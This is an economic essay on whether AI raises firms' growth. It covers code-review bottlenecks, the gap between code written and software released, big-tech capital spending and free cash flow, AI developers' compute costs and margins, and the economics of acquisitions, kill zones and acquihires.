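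As far as the data can show, the added pull requests contained real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer about doubled. The gains were much larger in projects started since 2022 (44 percent) than in older ones (12 percent, which could be chance). This agrees with Newman's observation that the most productive small teams using AI work on new projects, whereas a platform's most valuable code is mostly old.

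The extra output strained the next step, code review. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI systems reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent.

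The company did not undo changes more often afterward. Automated review may have been good enough, or the damage may take longer to appear than the study lasted. He et al. consider the company unusually well suited to AI and treat their results as an upper bound for other firms.

### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains through to software that reaches users. It studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table combines the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone.

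| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Lines of code exaggerate the gain in coding activity, because AI systems tend to write longer programs than people do. It is harder to explain by program length why releases grew so much less than commits.

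Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the bottleneck formula and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. Applied to each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, their estimates imply that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did everything else as before. Agents that work alongside programmers exceeded that limit, raising releases by about 20 percent, because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as AI takes over more of the process.

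In four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores, new apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially at Apple. But total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any of the four. Many of the extra apps found almost no users, and the data don't show whether the apps were not very good or people had no time to find them.

The study has limits that matter for platforms. It relies on public projects, so it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a better tool might raise revenue without any release. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so a burst of enthusiasm could explain part of the effect, though the matched comparisons and placebo tests make it unlikely to explain all of it.

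### How much code AI writes at Google and Anthropic

Sundar Pichai said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. In April 2026 he said the share had reached three quarters, with engineers approving the results. Anthropic put its own share at more than 80 percent in June 2026, according to SmarterX, and at 90 percent for September, according to Mint.

If AI writes 75 percent of the code and people write as much as before, the total has quadrupled. At 90 percent, it has grown tenfold. If people write less than before, the total may not have grown at all, so the AI share alone is weak evidence of how much output has grown. Google's staff and revenue have certainly not changed as they would have if its engineers had become four times as productive at everything they do.

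Anthropic also publishes the amount of code per engineer, which was about eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and 45 times in the third. That would be a more than fivefold rise in one quarter, while Anthropic's revenue rose 1.5-fold. If Claude wrote 90 percent of the code in the third quarter, the remaining 10 percent would be four and a half times what an average engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers do not write code by hand that much faster than they did two years ago, so part of the "human" code probably comes from other automated tools, or today's counts include much code that nobody would have bothered to write in 2024.

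### The steps that still need people

The pressure is clearest in code review. An engineer who spent two and a half hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 112 hours a week to read 45 times as much. Unless people at Anthropic have become much faster at reviewing code, they must be reading a far smaller share of it than they used to.

Open-source projects show the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), a paper on AI research code, covers 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automation, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people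 wrote together with AI closed without any explicit review.

People can take longer to review AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds than human-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval. A firm can accept the delay, or it can let AI systems approve changes and accept more risk. Letting AI systems approve changes allows output to grow without more staff, and the company in the study had begun to do this.

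Someone also has to decide what the software should do. Newman points out that Windows and Office would not be ten times better if Microsoft's engineers worked ten times faster, and that customers might not want ten times as many updates. A company with a few mature products that speeds up its coding soon runs short of changes worth making. It could start more products instead. Newman describes a programmer in Beijing, Liu Xiaopai, who runs one or two dozen products mostly alone and reports more than $1 million a year in profit. Liu uses AI to name products and check web addresses as well as to code, because he estimates that programmers make up only 20 to 30 percent of the staff at a typical Chinese internet company.

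A large firm could run thousands of such product lines with few employees, and each might earn a little. But judging by the app stores, total earnings would probably rise much more slowly than the number of products.

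## Whether physical capital limits AI firms as it did not limit software

Agents that run a firm's products need chips, buildings and electricity. Google, Amazon and Meta needed these too, but for most of their history they could easily pay for them from their earnings. The table gives capital expenditure as a percentage of revenue, calculated from annual reports for the years to 2025. It includes Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June, because it is the fourth big builder of data centers.

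| | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7% | 6% | 24% | 3% |
| 2015 | 13% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 2018 | 18% | 6% | 25% | 11% |
| 2021 | 10% | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| 2024 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 18% |
| 2025 | 23% | 18% | 35% | 23% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 40% | 38% | 54% | 43% |

The platforms always needed physical capital. Facebook spent about a quarter of its revenue on it in 2012, soon after opening its first data center, and Amazon had to build warehouses. But the share of revenue that Google and Meta spent on physical capital rose and fell without a clear trend until 2024. Since then the share has risen at all four companies, and it has almost tripled at Google and Amazon.

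Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. This total includes equipment that Microsoft leases, which the table leaves out. Their combined revenue rose by 18 percent, from about $412 billion to $486 billion. If both rates continued, capital expenditure would equal revenue in less than two years, so spending growth will have to slow or revenue growth speed up. Fitzgerald expects the four to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37 percent more.

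### What an AI answer costs to serve

A search engine looks up pages it has already indexed, and it can store and reuse the results of popular searches. A language model computes each answer afresh, and for every token it writes, a chip runs a calculation involving billions of the model's parameters. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with such a model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

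The gap in electricity use between AI and web search has narrowed for short answers. Google estimated in 2009 that a search used about 0.3 watt-hours, and in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini app used 0.24. Agents use much more electricity because they read and write far more text.

Suppose a company can rent an AI chip for $3 an hour and the chip handles 1,000 tokens a second. A million tokens then cost 83 cents. A 400-token answer costs a thirtieth of a cent, but an agent that works through 3 million tokens to repair a program costs $2.50 and occupies the chip for 50 minutes. If customers ordered ten million such repairs a day, the company would need about 350,000 chips running around the clock. A few engineers can write software that serves any number of users, but the company would still need twice as many chips to do twice as many repairs.

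### A software margin with a shorter life

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's was 85 percent in the first half of 2026, when it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A year earlier it was 12 percent. The 2024 margin was reportedly minus 94 percent, and in 2025 Anthropic hoped to reach 77 percent by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). By comparison, the software companies Adobe and Salesforce had gross margins of 89 percent in fiscal 2024 and 77 percent in fiscal 2025, respectively.

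Anthropic already has the gross margin of a software company, but its product ages much faster. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A software company can sell a program for years after writing it, but Anthropic has to keep training new models to maintain its sales, and it books that cost as research. Its gross margin for the first half of 2026 would be about 55.5 percent if half of its research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, and roughly 26 percent if all of it did.

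Most of Anthropic's computing goes into this research. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That $7.33 billion was 1.6 times its revenue.

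Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue per dollar spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio then fell to about $1.73 in the third quarter. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, higher than a year earlier, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters together. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that temporary discounts on computing from SpaceX had expired. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue it is meant to support.

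### Running out of free cash

The platforms used to fund their data centers from their own profits with plenty left over, but three of them no longer do. The table gives figures in billions of dollars. Amazon reports free cash flow over twelve-month periods, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| | Period | Cash from operations | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier |
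|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | −42.4 | 14.8 |
| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | −9.1 | 24.6 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | −2.1 | 10.6 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2026 | 58.0 | 18.6 | 25.7 |

Amazon's twelve-month figure was minus $7.6 billion one quarter earlier, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). The latest quarter was therefore about $35 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025.

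Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion it paid for a 2018 European Commission fine. The previous quarter was its first with negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

Alphabet is not short of money. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), partly because it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter.

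Meta went further in October with a plan to raise $97.5 billion. It sold $12.5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into common stock, and arranged to sell another $25 billion of common stock through forward sales, which bring in money only when Meta settles them later. Meta (2026) says it has not yet agreed the terms of the remaining $60 billion, which it may sell gradually on the market. Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that Nvidia will invest $3 billion in the offering, so a supplier is helping to fund its customer. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose both sales and part of its investment.

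Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for up to $115 billion. Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia (2026), in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*, report that cloud companies and data center developers had already raised more than $313 billion from investment-grade bonds in 2026, almost three times the total for all of 2025. Microsoft paid 1.05 percentage points more than the US government on its 40-year bonds, while Alphabet's similar bonds traded at about 1.33 points above government debt. On $25 billion, the difference would cost $70 million a year, which is trivial for either company. Lenders would limit these firms only if they refused to lend more or charged far higher rates. Investors are less eager for debt from weaker borrowers, and Oracle has already told its investors that it will borrow much less.

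### Renting the machines

Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, 3 percent of its revenue, because it rents most of its computers. Other firms will build those computers only if Anthropic first commits to pay. NDTV Profit (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion. Mint reports that about half falls due through 2030 and that another $150 billion to $175 billion of agreements have no fixed dollar amount.

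The first payments look manageable. Anthropic owes about $70 billion over the twelve months from the end of September, when it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its stock market listing in November added about $79 billion before fees (956 million new shares at $83 each). Its ability to make the later payments depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts would cost $103 billion a year on average once the hardware is in place. At the ratios of revenue to computing in the second and third quarters, that much computing would correspond to revenue of $214 billion and $178 billion respectively. The projection of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 falls between these figures, so Anthropic has committed to roughly the computing it expects to need, with little room for a bad year. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly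 strong* (2026), the main danger is a slowdown in demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Outside money matters a great deal to how fast such a firm can grow. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Suppose a firm had to pay for all its computing 15 months ahead from its own revenue. If each dollar of computing brought in $2.08, revenue could at most double about every 15 months, or grow about 1.8x a year, even if the firm spent all of it on computing. At $1.73 per dollar of computing, the maximum is about 1.55x a year.

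Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in a year, partly because the return on each dollar of computing had risen fivefold and partly because investors and cloud companies paid in advance. For growth to stay far above 1.8x a year, the return must keep rising or outsiders must keep paying. An organizational explosion funded only by a firm's own profits would need a much higher return, a much shorter wait for it, or both.

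### The wait for chips, memory, power and buildings

It takes time to turn money into working machines. TSMC makes the processor for an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the stacks of fast memory it needs. Another factory then joins the processor and memory on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into a building with a power connection large enough for a small city. The times below are rough estimates for adding new supply, not for buying what already exists.

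| Input | Time to add supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip packaging | 1 to 2 years | TSMC more than doubled its main type of packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025 |
| Memory | 2 to 4 years | Micron began building a plant in Idaho in 2023 and expected the first output in 2027 |
| Power connection | 3 to 7 years | Dominion Energy said in 2024 that the largest data centers in Virginia might wait up to seven years |
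| Building | 1 to 2 years | xAI fitted out an old factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 |

Firms can work on all four at once, so the slowest determines how long they wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. At that pace, a plant that applied in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, would start up in late 2027. Part of today's shortage therefore exists because suppliers made their plans before the boom, and that part should ease as newer projects open. Official limits on data centers could lengthen the wait.

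Nvidia is trying to secure its place in these queues. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion the year after and $26 billion later. If the $203 billion were the whole cost of the products Nvidia sold that year, its expected gross margin of 72 to 73 percent would imply sales of about $740 billion, 60 percent more than its latest quarterly sales multiplied by four.

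Nvidia has also signed up new partners for packaging and substrates, the boards on which chips sit, and has said it could pay suppliers in advance to help them expand faster. It has moved into buildings and power by guaranteeing $105 billion of credit for a data center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

In 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The delay held back spending even though Microsoft had both the money and the customers. The cut was only 3 percent, though, and Microsoft expects to make the purchases later.

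In October 2025 Microsoft expected to be short of AI capacity until at least the middle of 2026, according to Al Bayan's *إنفاق مايكروسوفت الضخم على الذكاء الاصطناعي يثير مخاوف المستثمرين*. It was still short in October 2026, although its capital expenditure had risen from about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $45.2 billion a year later.

### A hard limit or a high price

If nobody can make more of a scarce input, the firms that need it must wait, whatever they would pay, but if suppliers can make more at a higher cost, firms with high returns pay the higher price and keep growing.

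Power is a useful test because firms wait longest for it. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center earns $10 billion a year from renting out its computers and uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If the owner installed gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, electricity might cost an extra $50 per megawatt-hour, roughly doubling a typical industrial price. That would add $438 million a year, or about 4 percent of revenue, while opening a year earlier would bring in $10 billion. The owner should clearly install the turbines, and xAI did run its Memphis site partly on gas turbines while it waited for the grid.

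But the makers of large turbines are also booked years ahead. A firm that pays more to get a turbine sooner makes another buyer wait longer. The four companies in the first table can't all move up the queue this way, since they are mostly bidding against each other.

Prices have begun to rise accordingly. Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate* (2026) mentions higher memory and storage costs as part of Microsoft's spending. Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honor old orders, which it expects to lower its gross margin from 74.8 percent to 71 or 72 percent, and it plans to change its prices next fiscal year. Some of the 84 percent rise in capital expenditure therefore went to higher prices. If prices had risen by a fifth, the four companies would have bought about 53 percent more hardware (1.84 / 1.2 = 1.53).

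Higher prices are also increasing supply, so capacity is not fixed. TSMC expanded its packaging plants quickly once customers wanted them. Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

So far the evidence suggests that physical capital limits how fast AI firms grow more than how large they can become. Over a year or two, the supply of physical capital is close to fixed and firms have to wait for more. Over five years, high returns pay for more of almost everything, and AI can draw resources away from other uses. Data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. If their use doubled every year, it would reach 24 percent in four years, and only then would the growth of the whole power supply become the main constraint.

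If a firm needed new data centers for every round of growth, each round would probably take at least a year or two, however fast its agents worked.

The machines also wear out. Alphabet says about 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. A firm that spends $130 billion a year on such equipment will, after six years, need to spend that much every year just to keep the same number of machines running. Old code costs almost nothing to keep, which is another reason the platforms' early growth was cheaper.

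### Cheaper intelligence

A firm can do more with the same chips if each task takes less computing. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 to 7 cents between November 2022 and October 2024. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, with profit margins unchanged. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its AI agent Muse by more than 90 percent within a year.

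These efficiency gains could outweigh the physical limits for some time. If in one year a firm's stock of chips grew by 50 percent and the computing needed for a given task fell to a third, the firm could do 4.5 times as many tasks. Software improvements need no permits or building work and take effect on every chip the firm owns once installed, so this part of the growth loop can run much faster than construction.

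So far, though, cheaper tasks have not reduced the need for chips. Customers buy more tasks when the price falls, and many switch to better models as soon as they appear, which is why recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. The 7-cent price is for an ability that few businesses would now pay for. As AI became much cheaper to run, the four companies' capital spending rose faster than ever before.

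Efficiency gains also help a single firm less than they help the industry, because rivals find many of the same savings. If only one developer cut its computing per task to a third, it could sell three times as much from the same chips while its rivals waited for new ones. Once the rivals caught up, competition would pass most of the savings on to customers, and each firm's sales would again depend on how many chips it owned. A large, early order for chips and power is harder to copy than a better algorithm, because rivals that order later have to wait in the queue.

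## Whether incumbents buy or block their challengers

Rivals who copy a firm's improvements take away much of its lead, so a firm that could remove its rivals would keep more of its gains. A dominant platform can do this by buying a rival, as Google did with YouTube in 2006, or by copying its product. Facebook reportedly offered $3 billion for Snapchat in 2013. After Snapchat refused, Facebook's Instagram added its own version of Snapchat's "stories", posts that vanish after a day. By April 2017, Instagram's version had 200 million daily users, more than the 166 million who used Snapchat.

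A platform can also cut off a rival that depends on it. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, Facebook stopped Vine's users from looking up their Facebook friends in the app. More recently, large companies have hired a startup's best people and licensed its technology without buying the company.

Incumbents' attempts to buy or block challengers often fail. Snapchat survived and kept growing. Facebook launched Lasso, a copy of TikTok, in 2018 and closed it in 2020, and TikTok passed a billion monthly users in 2021.

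### Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in April 2012, when the photo app had about 30 million users and no revenue. In February 2014 it agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, about a tenth of Facebook's market value at the time. The agreed prices were roughly $33 per Instagram user and $42 per WhatsApp user.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". Shortly before the Instagram deal, he told his finance chief that buying companies like it would mainly give Facebook time to add their features before anyone else reached their scale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later quoted his emails when it sued Facebook over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

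*The Kill Zone*, by Motta and Shelegia, summarizes the FTC's account of how Facebook spotted threats. Facebook used Onavo, a company it owned that tracked what people did online, to see which apps were becoming popular. It could then copy those apps, refuse to let them work with Facebook, or buy them. Facebook bought Onavo in October 2013, after it bought Instagram and before it bought WhatsApp, so Onavo's data can help explain only the WhatsApp purchase.

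Facebook kept both Instagram and WhatsApp running, and each now has about 3 billion monthly users. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are 'Killer Acquisitions' by Tech Giants a Real Threat to Competition?* separates purchases meant to end a product from purchases meant to continue it, and Instagram and WhatsApp clearly belong to the second kind. Such a purchase can still remove a competitor, because people who leave Facebook for Instagram stay with the same company.

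### Why an expected purchase can put investors off

Economists usually expect acquisitions by incumbents to encourage startups, since founders and investors can hope to sell at a high price. Some venture capitalists instead describe a "kill zone" around the dominant platforms, where investors avoid funding startups because the platform may copy or buy them. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) models how this could happen even if the platform only buys startups.

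When a startup launches a platform with better technology than the incumbent's, users and app developers are still on the old one. Developers have to pay to adapt their apps to the new platform. If they expect the incumbent to buy the startup soon, they can save money by waiting, because the incumbent will add the new technology to its own platform and existing apps will work with it at no extra cost. If developers wait, the startup's platform has few apps, so few users switch.

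Suppose a million users each value the new technology at $40 a year more than the old one, and value having all the apps at $30 a year. The trouble of switching costs them between $0 and $100, spread evenly across users. Each developer earns $1 a year from every user it reaches on the new platform, and adapting an app costs $1 million.

| | Startup stays independent for two years | Incumbent buys it after one year |
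|---|---|---|
| User's gain from switching if every developer adapts | $80 | $40 |
| Share of users who would then switch | 80% | 40% |
| Each developer's revenue from them | $1.6 million | $0.4 million |
| Do developers adapt? | Yes | No |
| Share of users who switch in the end | 80% | 10% |

In the second case developers stay away, so a user who switches gains only $10 ($40 for the technology minus $30 for the missing apps). The startup attracts an eighth as many users as in the first case, even though its technology is the same.

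Each developer's choice also depends on what it expects other developers to do. In this example, no developer would adapt if everyone expected the others to stay away, even with two years of independence. Kamepalli and colleagues get a single outcome by assuming that each developer has slightly different information about the new platform's quality.

The lack of users then lowers the sale price. If only one company is likely to buy the startup, the price depends mostly on what the startup would be worth alone, which depends on how many users it has. Investors expect a low price, so they don't fund the startup. A founder could promise never to sell, but few people would believe it, since a monopolist earns more than two competitors together and can share the difference with the founder.

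In Kamepalli and colleagues' slides for a 2021 presentation, letting incumbents buy startups reduces entry only if the incumbent can dictate most of the terms. A startup that can demand a large part of the gain from merging would welcome the prospect of a sale, as the usual argument predicts. The reduction in entry is also smaller if apps and contacts carry over easily from one platform to another.

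### What investors did after the purchases

Kamepalli and colleagues studied the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2016, seven by Google and two by Facebook. For each purchase, they tracked the share of all software venture capital that went to similar startups. Over the next three years, that share fell by more than 40 percent and the number of deals fell by more than 20 percent. After 178 large software purchases by other buyers, investment in similar startups rose. The paper's first version reports a rise of over 40 percent and describes the evidence as only suggestive.

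Nine purchases is a small sample, and the number of deals for similar startups was already falling before the purchases, although it fell faster afterward. Some of those startups may also have existed only in the hope of being the one Google or Facebook bought. To test this, Kamepalli and colleagues left out the closest substitutes, and the result became slightly stronger.

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, used a much larger sample of 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021, and added Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM to the list of buyers. They compared markets in which one of the six had bought a company with similar markets in which none had. Over five years, the entry rate of new firms fell by more than 20 percent relative to the comparison markets in both the United States and Europe, and venture funding in Europe fell by 56 percent. The American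 markets where one of the six bought a company had attracted unusually many startups before the first purchase, so part of the fall could be popular markets cooling down, though the two groups had followed parallel trends until then. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, also found a clear negative effect on investment.

Other studies find that acquisitions attract venture investment to the acquired startup's field. Bauer and Prado's *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups* covers 32,367 venture deals from 2010 to 2020, including 392 purchases by the five largest technology companies. In the four quarters after a purchase, the number of American venture deals in the same industry segment rose by 21 percent and funding by 31 percent. The effect usually faded after a few quarters. Jin, Leccese and Wagman's *The Signaling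 Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (2025) follows 2,023 American startups acquired between 2014 and 2016. Average venture investment in their business areas tripled relative to comparable areas, and purchases by the largest platforms had much the same effect as purchases by other buyers. But the five biggest technology companies made only about 1.4 percent of technology acquisitions in the 2010s, so the sample probably includes only a few dozen of theirs. Jin and Wagman disclose consulting work for some of the companies covered, and Jin spent a year at Amazon.

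The results may be compatible. A purchase could attract investment for a few quarters by showing that an area is valuable, while fear of the new owner might keep money out over the following years. The effect could also differ between startups. *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, a theoretical paper, finds that purchases encourage startups that expect an offer and discourage those that don't. The University of Lausanne's *Is it time to rethink Big Tech's acquisition model?* describes preliminary estimates by the economist Luise Eisfeld that a ban on all startup purchases would reduce entry by as much as 20 percent, but a ban on mergers between established firms and more mature startups might increase it. The case for a kill zone is therefore strongest for large purchases in markets with network effects, such as that of WhatsApp, and weak in general.

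### Purchases that nobody had to report

American law requires companies to report large acquisitions to competition authorities before completing them, but most startups are too small for this rule to apply. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) examined acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made without filing a report. According to The Mac Observer's *FTC Reveals its Study on Acquisitions From Big Tech*, it counted 616 deals worth at least $1 million each, about one a month per company. Of these, 94 exceeded the size that normally requires a report, though they may have been exempt for other reasons.

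In 79 percent of the deals, founders and key employees received part of their pay later or only under certain conditions, and nearly 77 percent of the deals included non-compete clauses. Deferred pay gives the team a reason to stay, and non-compete clauses stop its members from founding a rival. Small purchases like these may have been worth more to the platforms for their skilled people than for their revenue.

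### How much growth the platforms bought

Instagram contributed a good deal of Meta's growth. It earned $32.4 billion in revenue in 2021, according to figures Meta filed in court, which was 27 percent of the company's total. Meta's revenue grew 23-fold between 2012 and 2021, or about 42 percent a year. Without Instagram's revenue, it would have grown 17-fold, or 37 percent a year.

The true contribution could be larger than five points a year, because an independent Instagram would have taken users and advertisers from Facebook and slowed Facebook's growth further. It could also be smaller, because Instagram sold its ads through Facebook's advertising system, so some of its revenue came from tools that Facebook had built. The same uncertainty applies to Google's YouTube on a smaller scale, since YouTube ads brought in about a tenth of Google's revenue in 2024.

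A platform that buys a fast-growing company looks as if it has found a way to grow faster, even if its own engineers work no better than before. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation* (2024), which tracks patents, finds that an acquisition increases the buyer's effort to develop the acquired technology only temporarily. The growth rates of Google and Meta therefore overstate the strength of their internal feedback loops, which supports the view that such loops tend to fade.

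A firm could in principle feed an organizational explosion by using its size to buy other firms and its new size to buy more, as long as it gained from each purchase. Buying at market value isn't enough. If a company worth $900 billion issues $100 billion of new shares to buy a company worth $100 billion, it is then worth $1 trillion, and each old share is worth what it was before. To gain, it has to buy at a discount or make the new business grow faster than its previous owners could. A human-run company struggles to speed up the growth of one acquired business after another because its managers are busy and the new staff work differently. An AI-run firm that could install copies of its best team in every business it bought might find this much easier.

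A firm that removes its rivals removes one obstacle to outgrowing its field. If Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had been separate companies, competition might have limited the growth of each. Owning all three helped Meta reach most of the people it could reach, but it still had to compete with TikTok and YouTube for their time, and its revenue is about 0.2 percent of world output.

### AI developers beside the incumbents

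Incumbents do not always absorb their challengers. OpenAI and Anthropic became giants in their own right, partly with money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27 percent after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Amazon now owns about 11 percent of Anthropic and Alphabet about 10 percent, although Alphabet sells Gemini, which competes directly with Anthropic's Claude.

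The incumbents had good reasons to invest. AI developers spend much of what they raise on renting computers, often from the incumbents themselves, and a stake offsets part of the loss if the challenger wins. If Anthropic took a customer who would have brought Google $100 of profit, and earned $100 itself, Alphabet's share would be worth about $10. A stake of that size is too small to make Google stop competing and far too small to give it control.

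The kill zone model also fits AI poorly, because a language model, unlike a social network, works just as well with one customer as with many. Most programs that use one developer's model can switch to another's with small changes, and customers pay for the service directly. A startup with a better model can therefore earn money at once, whether or not people expect Google to buy it.

Chips fit the model better. Programmers who use Nvidia's CUDA software would have to rewrite their programs to switch to a rival's chips, so they are in the same position as the app developers. If they expect Nvidia to absorb a promising rival, they have a reason to wait instead of switching.

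The incumbents are also closely tied to each other. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the British competition regulator found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. A challenger funded by several of them is hard for any one of them to shut out, but it may also hesitate to compete with all of them at once.

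### Hiring the team and leaving the company

Since 2024, large companies have often taken what they wanted from AI startups without buying them. The prices below come from company announcements or press reports.

| Date | Large company | Startup | Price | What the large company got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | about $0.65 billion | A license, the chief executive and most of the staff |
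| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | about $2.7 billion | A license, both founders and some researchers |
| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 49 percent of the company, and its chief executive |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | about $2.4 billion | A license, the chief executive and some engineers |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | about $20 billion | A license, the chief executive and key engineers |

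The five deals cost about $40 billion in total, compared with the $28 billion that Google and Facebook paid for the nine companies in the *Kill Zone* study. Olson (2025), in *Big Tech 'Acquihiring' Is an Ugly but Useful Trend*, points out that such deals avoid antitrust scrutiny and remove potential rivals more cheaply, but leave venture investors with smaller returns. If AI startups usually ended this way, investors would have the same reason not to fund them as in the kill zone model.

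Companies that avoid a merger review can still be investigated. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* describes this as part of a three-year investigation of Nvidia's conduct.

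Anthropic, which supplied Claude models to the coding-assistant startup Windsurf, also sharply reduced the startup's direct access to them in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Google hired Windsurf's leaders weeks later. An AI-run firm whose workers are models rented from an AI developer could lose most of its workforce in the same way.

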